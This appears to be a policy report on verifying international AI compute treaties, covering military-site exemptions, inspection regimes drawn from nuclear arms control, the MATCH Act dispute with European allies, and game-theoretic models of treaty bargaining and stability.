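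Negotiators could avoid much of this by applying the same rules whatever the computing is for, since a run of 10²⁴ operations is equally large whoever carries it out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do this in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which covers every cluster larger than 16 H100s, regardless of its owner. They acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring" of their data centres, including those that do no AI work. The boundary would become a problem again if one of these agencies asked for special treatment.

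### What inspection reveals and exemption hides

Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state that proves its compliance may make itself less secure. For example, a rival could use a list of a state's military data centres to plan sabotage or bombing. Data centres are vulnerable to such attacks because they are large, unfortified buildings that depend on power lines and cooling equipment.

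The number of chips would show how much a country was investing in military AI, and a record of what those chips computed would reveal far more. A sudden increase in the analysis of images from one stretch of coast could reveal a planned operation. The code for a hacking tool could show the other side which of its own systems were vulnerable.

MIRI's draft would create these risks at a low threshold. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to report all the code and data to the treaty's technical body beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the US Navy wanted to train a model to detect Chinese submarines, a Chinese inspector could examine the plan and refuse permission. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they had seen.

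An exemption would avoid all this but give the government a place to do forbidden work. A laboratory that could no longer train large models commercially might move its staff and code to an exempt site under a defence contract. The other party could not tell whether this had happened and might use its own exemption in the same way as a precaution, so the two governments might end up racing in secret even if both wanted to comply.

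The risk would grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If methods kept improving at that rate inside exempt sites, the same chips could, in the third year, train a model that would have needed nine times as many operations in the first.

### What a one per cent exemption would allow

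Suppose a treaty exempted 1 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide, and one government controlled all the exempt chips. If each performed like an H100, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 per cent use for 90 days would give:

20,200,000 × 1% = 202,000 chips

202,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

(A day has 86,400 seconds.) The result is about 600 times MIRI's limit, and the chips would pass that limit in less than four hours. By comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

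This calculation assumes that the exempt chips have fast enough connections to work together, and that the government stops using them for anything else. An army that bought the chips for intelligence work would probably not spare all of them for three months, but a run using only a tenth of them would still be about 60 times over the limit.

Other assumptions make the figure too low. Many of the chips in the count are faster than an H100, and developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats, which roughly double an H100's speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent use, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The exempt chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than even the most permissive proposals would allow, with their limit of 10²⁷.

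The same arithmetic gives the largest exemption that would keep a party below the limit. At 40 per cent use, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days and 1.3 × 10²² in a year.

| Training limit | Exempt H100s that could reach it in 90 days | Exempt H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 320 | About 80 |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 320,000 | About 80,000 |

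No major military power is likely to accept an exemption of 80 chips, but an exemption of 80,000, which would cover a machine nearly twice the size of El Capitan, might be acceptable. The dilemma is therefore much worse under a strict treaty than under a permissive one. But the larger exemption would not stay safe for long. If training methods improved threefold a year, it would have to fall to about 9,000 chips within two years to keep the same limit on capability.

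### Four ways to treat secret sites

Negotiators could exclude military sites completely or exempt a declared number of chips. They could also use managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Or they could isolate a site electronically and let out only a statement that it has kept to the rules.

| Approach | What it proves | What it reveals | Maturity |
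|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nothing about the excluded sites | Almost nothing | Ready, with many precedents |
| Declared ceiling | The most computing a party can do unseen, if the chip register is complete | The number of exempt chips and its growth | Counting methods exist, but no complete register |
| Managed access | How many chips a site has and how they are connected, but little about their work | The site's location, size, layout and power supply | Routine for missiles and chemical plants, untried for AI chips |
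| Isolated site | That the monitored chips kept to the rule | That the site exists, and a yes or no | Main hardware not yet built |

A treaty could exclude military and intelligence computing entirely. The United States has usually insisted on a national security exclusion when it opened civilian industries to inspectors. President Johnson's nuclear offer contained one, and so does the supplementary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 2009. If the treaty capped training, a full exclusion would let a government exempt any site it chose from the cap. Satellites could probably detect a site with 202,000 H100s, which would draw about 200 megawatts, but they could not show what was being trained there.

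An AI treaty could let each government exempt some of its registered chips from inspection, up to a declared limit. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for this too. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a submarine, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount. If a government's limit were 50,000 chips and inspectors could not find 80,000 of its registered chips, it would have to explain the other 30,000.

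This approach is attractive to armed forces because inspectors would not need to enter exempt buildings. However, it depends on a complete census of older chips, and it would not limit what the exempt ones were used for. Scattering them among small sites might not prevent their use for training large models. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to do such training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.

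**Managed access.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the owner of a sensitive site cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors come in. An AI treaty would need different rules, because its inspectors would be checking the computers themselves. Inspectors might count the chips in covered racks, measure the power supply and trace the cables. If the links between groups of chips were kept slow, as described earlier, they could also rule out most large training runs. But the armed forces would have to accept slow links in their own machines, which could make other demanding work, such as simulating nuclear weapons, much slower.

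MIRI's draft takes a version of this approach. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access, but the rules would still apply to them, including the rule about switching off chips that inspectors cannot check. Scher and colleagues concede that varying procedures by site could damage the treaty if governments thought the differences unfair. Congress might also weaken this approach by giving the President a right to refuse inspections, as it did for chemical plants.

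**An isolated site.** Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting flexHEG devices, which monitor a chip's work from inside a sealed case, in some government or military data centres. These sites would have no connection to outside networks, and only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance" would leave them. A statement could be as short as a signed message that no training run had exceeded 10²⁴ operations that month. If the format never varied, the owner's officials could check that each statement contained nothing else before releasing it.

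This would reveal the least information relative to what it proved, but both governments would have to trust the device. Foreign inspectors would probably still need to visit sometimes to check that nobody had opened the case or added unmonitored chips. The owner would worry about backdoors. Aarne and Petrie's idea is to pair a processor from each side and lock the device when their results differ. This looks dangerous for military computers, because a fault or sabotage could shut them down during a war. Generals would more easily accept a device that reported the mismatch and kept working.

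Isolated sites, like any targeted deployment, would have to be combined with a wide search for undeclared chips. They would also take years to set up. Harack and colleagues estimate that data-centre rules would take five years of serious effort. This estimate already allows for secret military uses, so the extra difficulty of military sites need not add to it.

The isolated site is the most promising of these arrangements for a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, because it could check the work without exposing it. Until the hardware for it exists, managed access with slow links between chips seems the best substitute. A declared ceiling could be enough for a treaty with a limit near 10²⁷, at least for the first year or two.

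### Inspections of American nuclear forces

The United States has let its main rival inspect some of its most sensitive military sites. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, was in force from 1994 to 2009. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years, according to Scher and colleagues. The two sides also shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret it.

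Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes a shared database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of the weapons the treaty covered. Each side could check the entries through 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for places with only non-deployed ones.

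During a visit to a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This very simple form of managed access worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads.

Both governments used these rights fully. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections by the two sides together, slightly more than the full quota for nine years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side".

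Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. Weaker nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. Baker concludes that AI treaties could reduce secrecy concerns to a level governments have managed before if researchers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

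His evidence about location is persuasive. If Washington could tell Moscow where its nuclear bases were, it could probably tell Beijing where some of its military data centres are. But New START never required either side to disclose the positions of its submarines at sea, the forces that rely most on hiding. Data centres, unlike missile silos, are also not built to withstand an attack. The precedent is weaker still for checking the work inside a site, because inspectors can count a covered warhead without learning how it works, while verifying a training cap requires some knowledge of what the chips compute.

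### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to suspend them because of COVID-19. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty therefore had no inspections for almost six of its 15 years.

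The loss made compliance harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Short-notice inspections of missiles chosen by the inspectors might have helped settle whether it did.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official who accuses Russia of having violated the treaty for years, objects to the lack of verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing replaced it. *After New START* (2026) explains that the United States now relies mainly on satellites and similar methods, which give less confidence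 than inspections.

New START is good evidence that the American armed forces can accept foreign inspectors for years, but poor evidence that the access will last. A similar loss of access would do more damage to an AI treaty, because satellites can still photograph missile silos after inspectors leave but can't show what a processor is computing. An AI treaty would therefore need to state what would happen if one side closed its military sites, and how quickly the other could respond.

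### The biological weapons protocol

The United States made the opposite choice in 2001, when it rejected a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has been in force since 1975 without inspectors, and its members had been negotiating the protocol since 1995. It would have covered biodefence sites as well as commercial ones. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that his government would not support the text, even with changes. The talks, which ran by consensus, then collapsed.

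American officials doubted that visits would catch violators, because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and can quickly remove the evidence. They also said the protocol would expose American biodefence work and weaken export controls on biological equipment.

Their concern for biodefence had some basis. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market. Officials said both projects were defensive and legal, but some arms-control experts doubted it. Declarations and visits might have revealed such work, or forced the government to conceal it. A military AI laboratory that studied dangerous models to defend against them would face the same difficulty.

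American nuclear forces were at least as sensitive as American biodefence laboratories, so secrecy alone does not explain why Washington accepted START I and rejected the protocol. American officials expected to learn a great deal from START inspections about missiles that could destroy their country, and inspectors could recognise and count those missiles. They expected to learn much less from visits to foreign laboratories. The George W. Bush administration's general scepticism of arms-control treaties also played a part. In December 2001, the administration announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

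AI computing has features of both cases. A large cluster is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but its owner can switch between legal and forbidden work even faster. If the US government came to fear Chinese military AI as it once feared Soviet missiles, and had a reliable way to check what chips were doing, it might well accept inspections of its own military sites. With today's verification methods, it could repeat most of the objections it made in 2001.

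### The reported understanding on military decisions

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

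Bessent at one point applied the commitment to "any military decisions", but later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would leave many smaller decisions to machines, such as whether a drone should fire at a single vehicle. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear, since it could describe both an officer who studies a recommendation for an hour and one who approves a hundred targets in a minute.

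He announced no inspections or other verification. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed to create the Super Intelligence Dialogue in September. They could discuss the arrangement there.

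Verifying such a promise would be harder than verifying a cap on training. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to remain only partly verifiable even after five years of serious effort. Aarne and Petrie consider putting monitoring devices in drones so that states could prove that a person was in control, but call the idea "quite speculative". An army might replace the monitored chip with an ordinary one when war broke out. A rival could hardly inspect the drone closely enough to prevent the swap without learning how the drone worked.

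A treaty on training would not need to solve that problem, because weapons normally run models already trained in a data centre. The November understanding does not limit training or the number of military chips. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition and American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The understanding suggests that both leaders are willing to discuss military AI, but it is very weak evidence that either would open a military data centre to the other.

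## Where allied governments stand

The chip rules may affect an American ally as a buyer of controlled chips, a supplier of chips or the machines that make them, or a future party to a treaty. The Netherlands fits all three. Dutch companies use Nvidia processors, ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government signed a declaration on AI safety in November 2026. A government's reasons for wanting equal treatment depend on its role. The table lists the likely interests for each role, which are inferences rather than stated policies.

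| Role | Main interest | Reciprocity that matters most | Bargaining strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A reliable supply of chips | The same rule for local and American owners | Low, unless another country sells comparable chips |
| Supplier | Control of its own trade policy | A say in writing the rules | High, but expensive to use |
| Treaty party | Proof that the largest AI powers are complying | A right to inspect American and Chinese sites | Depends on whether the treaty needs its signature |

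### Buyers of American chips

A foreign chip buyer may care less that chips in Virginia are exempt than that a nearby American competitor faces lighter checks. The Chip Security Act's attestation option favours American companies, so Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, might have to let auditors count its chips in Finland, while its American rival CoreWeave could sign a statement about its chips in Norway. The audit might cost Nebius little, but a customer with secrets to protect could prefer a company that outside auditors don't visit.

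European officials have objected before to American chip rules that sort allies into tiers. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let ten EU members buy unlimited advanced chips and capped sales to each of the other 17 at 790 million points of processing performance over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved American cloud companies could have built data centres in the capped countries without counting against those caps. On the day of publication, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They wanted equal access for all EU members but did not ask for checks on American soil. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

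European data law could cause more trouble than the location check. A chip's signed reply contains no personal data, but a record of who uses each chip might. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if the transfer would conflict with EU or member-state law. If BIS asked a company in Frankfurt for customer records, the law could therefore forbid the company from handing them over.

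In Southeast Asia, some governments cooperate with American controls but keep control of enforcement. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in February 2025 that his country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though companies there should take them into account. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud under Singapore's own law for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would use the servers. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export or tranship American AI chips. Malaysian officials run the permit system and keep its records. If Commerce accepted such records as part of a chip security mechanism, it could get much of the information it wants without sending its own auditors.

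Gulf governments have more openly accepted oversight in exchange for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The announcement mentioned no matching checks in the United States. These deals suggest that a buyer may accept one-sided checks if the reward is large enough, but the same government might still refuse them in a treaty that also restricted its own AI development.

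### Suppliers and the MATCH Act

The United States can attach conditions to Nvidia's chips by itself, but China can also buy chipmaking machines from companies in the Netherlands and Japan. Washington has usually tightened its own rules on these machines first and given the two allies time to follow. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

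The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would give the Departments of Commerce and State 60 days to list the relevant machines and the Chinese plants that might use them. Within 150 days, the departments would have to tell Congress whether each allied supplier had adopted controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. If an ally had not, and diplomacy had failed, Commerce would extend American jurisdiction to that country's machines.

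The US Commerce Department's legal claim over foreign-made machines would rest on the American technology inside them. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is the MATCH Act?*, explains that a foreign product normally comes under American export law if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. The MATCH Act would lower that threshold to zero, so a Dutch machine worth tens of millions of euros could need an American licence because of a single American component.

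Faisal reports that the version going into the defence bill has a 150-day period, which would end on 30 May 2027 if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026. A House committee's version allowed 240 days, which would move the deadline to late August. Faisal also reports that negotiators dropped a ban, included in earlier drafts, on ASML servicing restricted machines in China. The company would instead need American permission.

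The MATCH Act is more reciprocal than the Chip Security Act in one respect. The Senate text would require Commerce to apply the same countrywide controls to American-made equipment, and Senator Ricketts (2026), its lead sponsor, promises that the controls will apply "uniformly" to the United States and its allies. But American officials would choose the machines and judge whether an ally's rules were good enough. Commerce "may" lift its controls if the ally complied, but "shall" restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

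The burden would also be uneven. According to the bill's House sponsor, cited by Hamamoto, chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China but only the third largest American one. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year. That would be about €9 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter, when its total sales were €11.7 billion.

### The Dutch and Japanese responses

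The Dutch government objects that each country should set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to an 18 November report (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the US bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

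Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Germany has its own commercial interest, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Šefčovič, now the EU's trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". He also said that Europe's existing controls work and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

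The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said in September that he was confident of reaching a workable agreement. By early December he was calling the bill "extremely unwise". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, repeated the remark. He then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

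These statements are good evidence that European governments want equal control over rules that affect them, but they don't show support for equal inspections, because none includes a request that the United States accept checks on its own data centres. The statements also contain no objection to export controls as such. The Netherlands introduced its own licensing rule for advanced chipmaking equipment in September 2023 and has widened it twice.

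Japan has also preferred to act through its own law. In July 2023 it restricted 23 types of equipment without singling out China, although the United States had named China 20 times in its announcement the previous October. Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* reported at the time that some officials in Tokyo feared the combative American approach would needlessly provoke Beijing. Japan added more equipment to its list in 2025, and China threatened to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025). This record suggests that Japan will accept much of what the United States wants if it can write the rule itself. It is weaker evidence of how Japan would react if the US Commerce Department claimed jurisdiction over Tokyo Electron's machines.

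### Whether suppliers could demand equal rules

South Korea and Taiwan could put even more pressure on the United States, because their companies make most AI chips and the memory for them. Either government could in theory withhold these supplies until Washington accepted checks on its own data centres. The threat would not be very believable, because TSMC earns roughly three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers and both governments depend on American military support.

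South Korea has made a more modest request, with its trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, saying in 2024 that countries and companies complying in good faith should get "some kind of carrots", Verdict reported. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China that need American equipment, and BIS ended their standing permission to receive it on 31 December 2025. The Senate's MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned factories from its countrywide controls. Seoul could therefore gain more by negotiating exemptions than by insisting on inspections in the United States.

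A treaty would give the suppliers better leverage. To register new chips, inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable factories in Asia and perhaps Europe. Governments there could refuse unless the same inspectors could also enter American data centres. Delaying a signature would harm them far less than stopping shipments. Complaints from West Germany and Japan helped produce President Johnson's offer to accept nuclear safeguards, but that offer was voluntary, and allies who wanted a binding duty would have to bargain harder.

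Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object if it signed an AI treaty as one. But the IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements made with Taipei and Washington around 1970, even though Taiwan has not been a member of the agency since 1971. A similar agreement could perhaps bring TSMC's factories under an AI treaty.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, gives some idea of what allied governments will say about outside testing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an early list of six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The next day's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the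 Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed. The United States, China, Germany, South Korea, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

The developers promise to support testing of their models by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that refused to give an evaluator its model weights could argue that existing practice did not require it. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise.

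The declaration contains no limit on training, no deadline and no penalty. It does not mention chips or data centres, and it gives no government the right to inspect anything in another country. On international cooperation over serious incidents, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

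The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it. The difference may only reflect a late edit. No version specifies what governments should verify.

The Paris Call shows that nine governments accept the principle of independent testing. President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in the talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). But a company that lets a friendly institute test a finished model reveals far less than a country that lets a rival's inspectors count its chips and check its training runs. A government could sincerely support independent testing and still refuse those inspections. Seven weeks earlier, France had not signed a call by leaders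 from more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

### Inspection of allied data centres

Neither the Paris Call nor the European statements on the MATCH Act offer to open an allied data centre to foreign inspectors. But European governments have accepted some domestic reporting that a treaty could build on. Under EU energy rules, operators must report every year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, which is about 500 H100s at roughly one kilowatt per chip. They report figures such as floor area and energy use but not the number of AI chips, and sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must also notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations,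 and the Commission can have it evaluated.

Britain has some experience of the technical side. Its AI Security Institute took part in the private-data trial with Anthropic and OpenMined. In 2007, Britain and Norway began practising how to verify that nuclear warheads had been dismantled. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country dismantling a mock warhead and Britain sent the inspectors, so Britain, the nuclear power, learned what it was like to be denied information. Allies could rehearse a data-centre inspection in the same way, taking turns as host and inspector. They would find practical problems, such as how long it takes to count chips or check wiring, but an exercise between friends would be a weak test of whether a determined cheat could fool the inspectors.

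An ally that accepted inspections under an AI treaty could also expose American companies to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each government responsible for plants on its territory, whoever owns them. If an AI treaty worked the same way, Dutch officials would have to admit inspectors to the data centres that Microsoft and Google run in the Netherlands. Both companies could then face international inspections in Europe before the United States had agreed to any at home. They would probably ask the US government to object, and the Dutch government would have to decide whether to put its treaty duties ahead of that objection.

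## How one-sided controls affect bargaining

Allied governments mostly dispute who should write the chip rules. China has more at stake, because the rules exist largely to keep the best American chips out of its hands. This could make a treaty easier or harder to reach. China would gain from any agreement that lifted the controls, but the United States may not want to give up the advantage they provide, and the better they work, the more it would be giving up.

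Most of that advantage comes from the bans on selling chips to China. Location checks and audits in countries such as Malaysia add to it by making the bans harder to evade. China would therefore gain little if Washington dropped the checks and kept the bans. Washington could instead relax a ban and keep the checks, for example by allowing sales to Chinese companies that let inspectors count the chips.

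### An illustrative model

Suppose one state restricts chip exports to another, and the two are considering a treaty that caps training runs. The numbers here are illustrative. Each state gains 10 from the other's verified restraint and loses 6 from being inspected. The controlling state gains 5 from the existing controls, and its rival loses 3.

| Arrangement | Controlling state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
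| No controls, no treaty | 0 | 0 |
| No controls, treaty | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Controls, no treaty | 5 | −3 |
| Treaty replaces controls | 4 | 4 |
| Treaty alongside controls | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Without controls, both sides would gain 4 by signing. Once controls exist, the result depends on whether the treaty replaces them. If it does, the rival would go from −3 to 4, but the controlling state would drop from 5 to 4, so it would refuse to sign. If the controls continue alongside the treaty, the controlling state would go from 5 to 9 and the rival from −3 to 1. Both would gain 4, the same as without controls.

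In this model, controls that stay in force whether or not the rival signs provide no leverage, because the rival loses the same amount either way. The rival has an extra incentive to sign only if the controlling state offers to lift the controls, and that offer lowers the controlling state's payoff by 5.

A partial deal could avoid the problem. If the treaty lifted half the controls, the controlling state's payoff would be 6.5 and the rival's 2.5, and both would be better off than before. The controlling state would gain as long as it gave up less than 80 per cent of the controls' value. The rival could also offer another concession, such as extra inspections of its own sites, in exchange for the removal of all the controls. The concession would have to raise the controlling state's payoff by more than 1 and lower the rival's by less than 7.

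### What the result depends on

The controlling state refuses a straight swap because the swap is worth 4 to it and refusing is worth 5. If less intrusive checks reduced the burden of inspection from 6 to 4, the treaty alone would be worth 6 and the controlling state would accept it. Starting with exports might help reduce that burden, since companies would find faults in the firmware and the landmark servers before anyone extended the checks to chips in Virginia. This is probably the best argument for deploying the mechanisms abroad first. It applies much less to checks on what chips compute, because the export rules do not require them.

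The controls may also lose value as smuggling continues or the rival's own chips improve. If their value fell below 4, the controlling state would accept the swap. A government that expects this has a reason to trade its controls away early, and its rival has a reason to wait.

Neither side has much reason to be honest about what the controls are worth. In 2025 China told its companies not to buy the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the American export limits. When the Trump administration approved sales of the much more powerful H200 that December, China told its technology companies to pause their orders. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as calling China's refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", though Khawam also thinks China wanted to protect its own chipmakers. If McGuire is right,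 China was pretending not to want the chips so that it could get better terms, and its refusals are poor evidence that the controls do it little harm.

The model also adds the values together, which is doubtful. A cap on training would make a large stock of chips less useful, although the chips could still run trained AI models for millions of users. If the controls were worth less than 1 to the controlling state under a cap, that state would refuse the treaty even if it could keep the controls.

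The model leaves out what each side would lose by restraining itself, and the United States would probably lose more. If its loss exceeded 4, the United States would refuse every version of the treaty in the table, with or without export controls.

Finally, the model assumes that a government will accept any improvement, however unequal. Continuing the controls would leave the rival with 1 and the controlling state with 9. In laboratory bargaining games, people often reject shares this small, even when refusing leaves them with nothing. Chinese leaders would also have to explain at home why foreign inspectors were entering their data centres while the chip bans continued.

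### Aarne and Petrie's stability model

Each side must also expect the other to keep to the treaty after signing it. Aarne and Petrie model this in Appendix B of their report on flexHEGs, the proposed sealed devices that would monitor a chip's work. In their model, two rival powers have an agreement, and each decides whether to honour it or secretly violate it. If one discovers the other's violation, the agreement collapses and both race to develop the most powerful AI.

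Honouring the agreement is worth 1 to each side, written U(C). Winning the race is worth U(W). P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. P(W | D) is the probability that the side that defects first goes on to win. A loser gets 0, and so does everyone after a catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if:

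U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 per cent. The left side becomes 1.35 × P(W | D), so the agreement is stable if P(W | D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. Cheating would make sense only if a government thought its odds of winning were roughly three to one or better. Aarne and Petrie think such odds are very unlikely if flexHEGs can reveal a violation quickly, because a short head start leaves the race nearly even.

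The 10 per cent figure is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. It is higher than the survey figure because the survey allowed for the possibility of international coordination and probably left out lesser catastrophes. The value of winning, U(W), is harder to estimate. It would be near 1 for a state that wanted only to keep its present position, and between 2 and 10 for one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. The figure of 1.5 is a compromise, and the result is sensitive to it.

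| U(W) | P(doom) | Agreement is stable if P(W \| D) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |

The appendix contains an error that makes agreements look more stable than they are when the prize is large. It gives 1 ÷ U(W) as the level of P(doom) above which racing is never worthwhile, however good the defector's chances, but the inequality above gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, but when it is 4, the published one gives 25 per cent and the correct one gives 75 per cent. The main example does not depend on this formula.

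Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as the same choice even when states start from unequal positions. They suggest that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join. With the values in their main example, however, it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if P(doom) were above about 17 per cent.

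Export controls could determine whether the leader joins the agreement. If the leader had a 70 per cent chance of winning, racing would be worth about 0.95 to it and it would join. If controls raised its chances to 80 per cent, it would stay out. The same change would reduce the value of racing for the other side from about 0.41 to 0.27, making that side keener to sign. To solve this, Aarne and Petrie propose that the side that is behind offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader.

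Their model gives both sides the same P(W | D), which requires each to detect the other's violations about equally fast. One-sided checks would make the two values differ. If the United States could monitor Chinese data centres but China could not monitor American ones, P(W | D) might be 0.55 for China and 0.80 for the United States. China would then have no reason to cheat, but it would know that the United States did.

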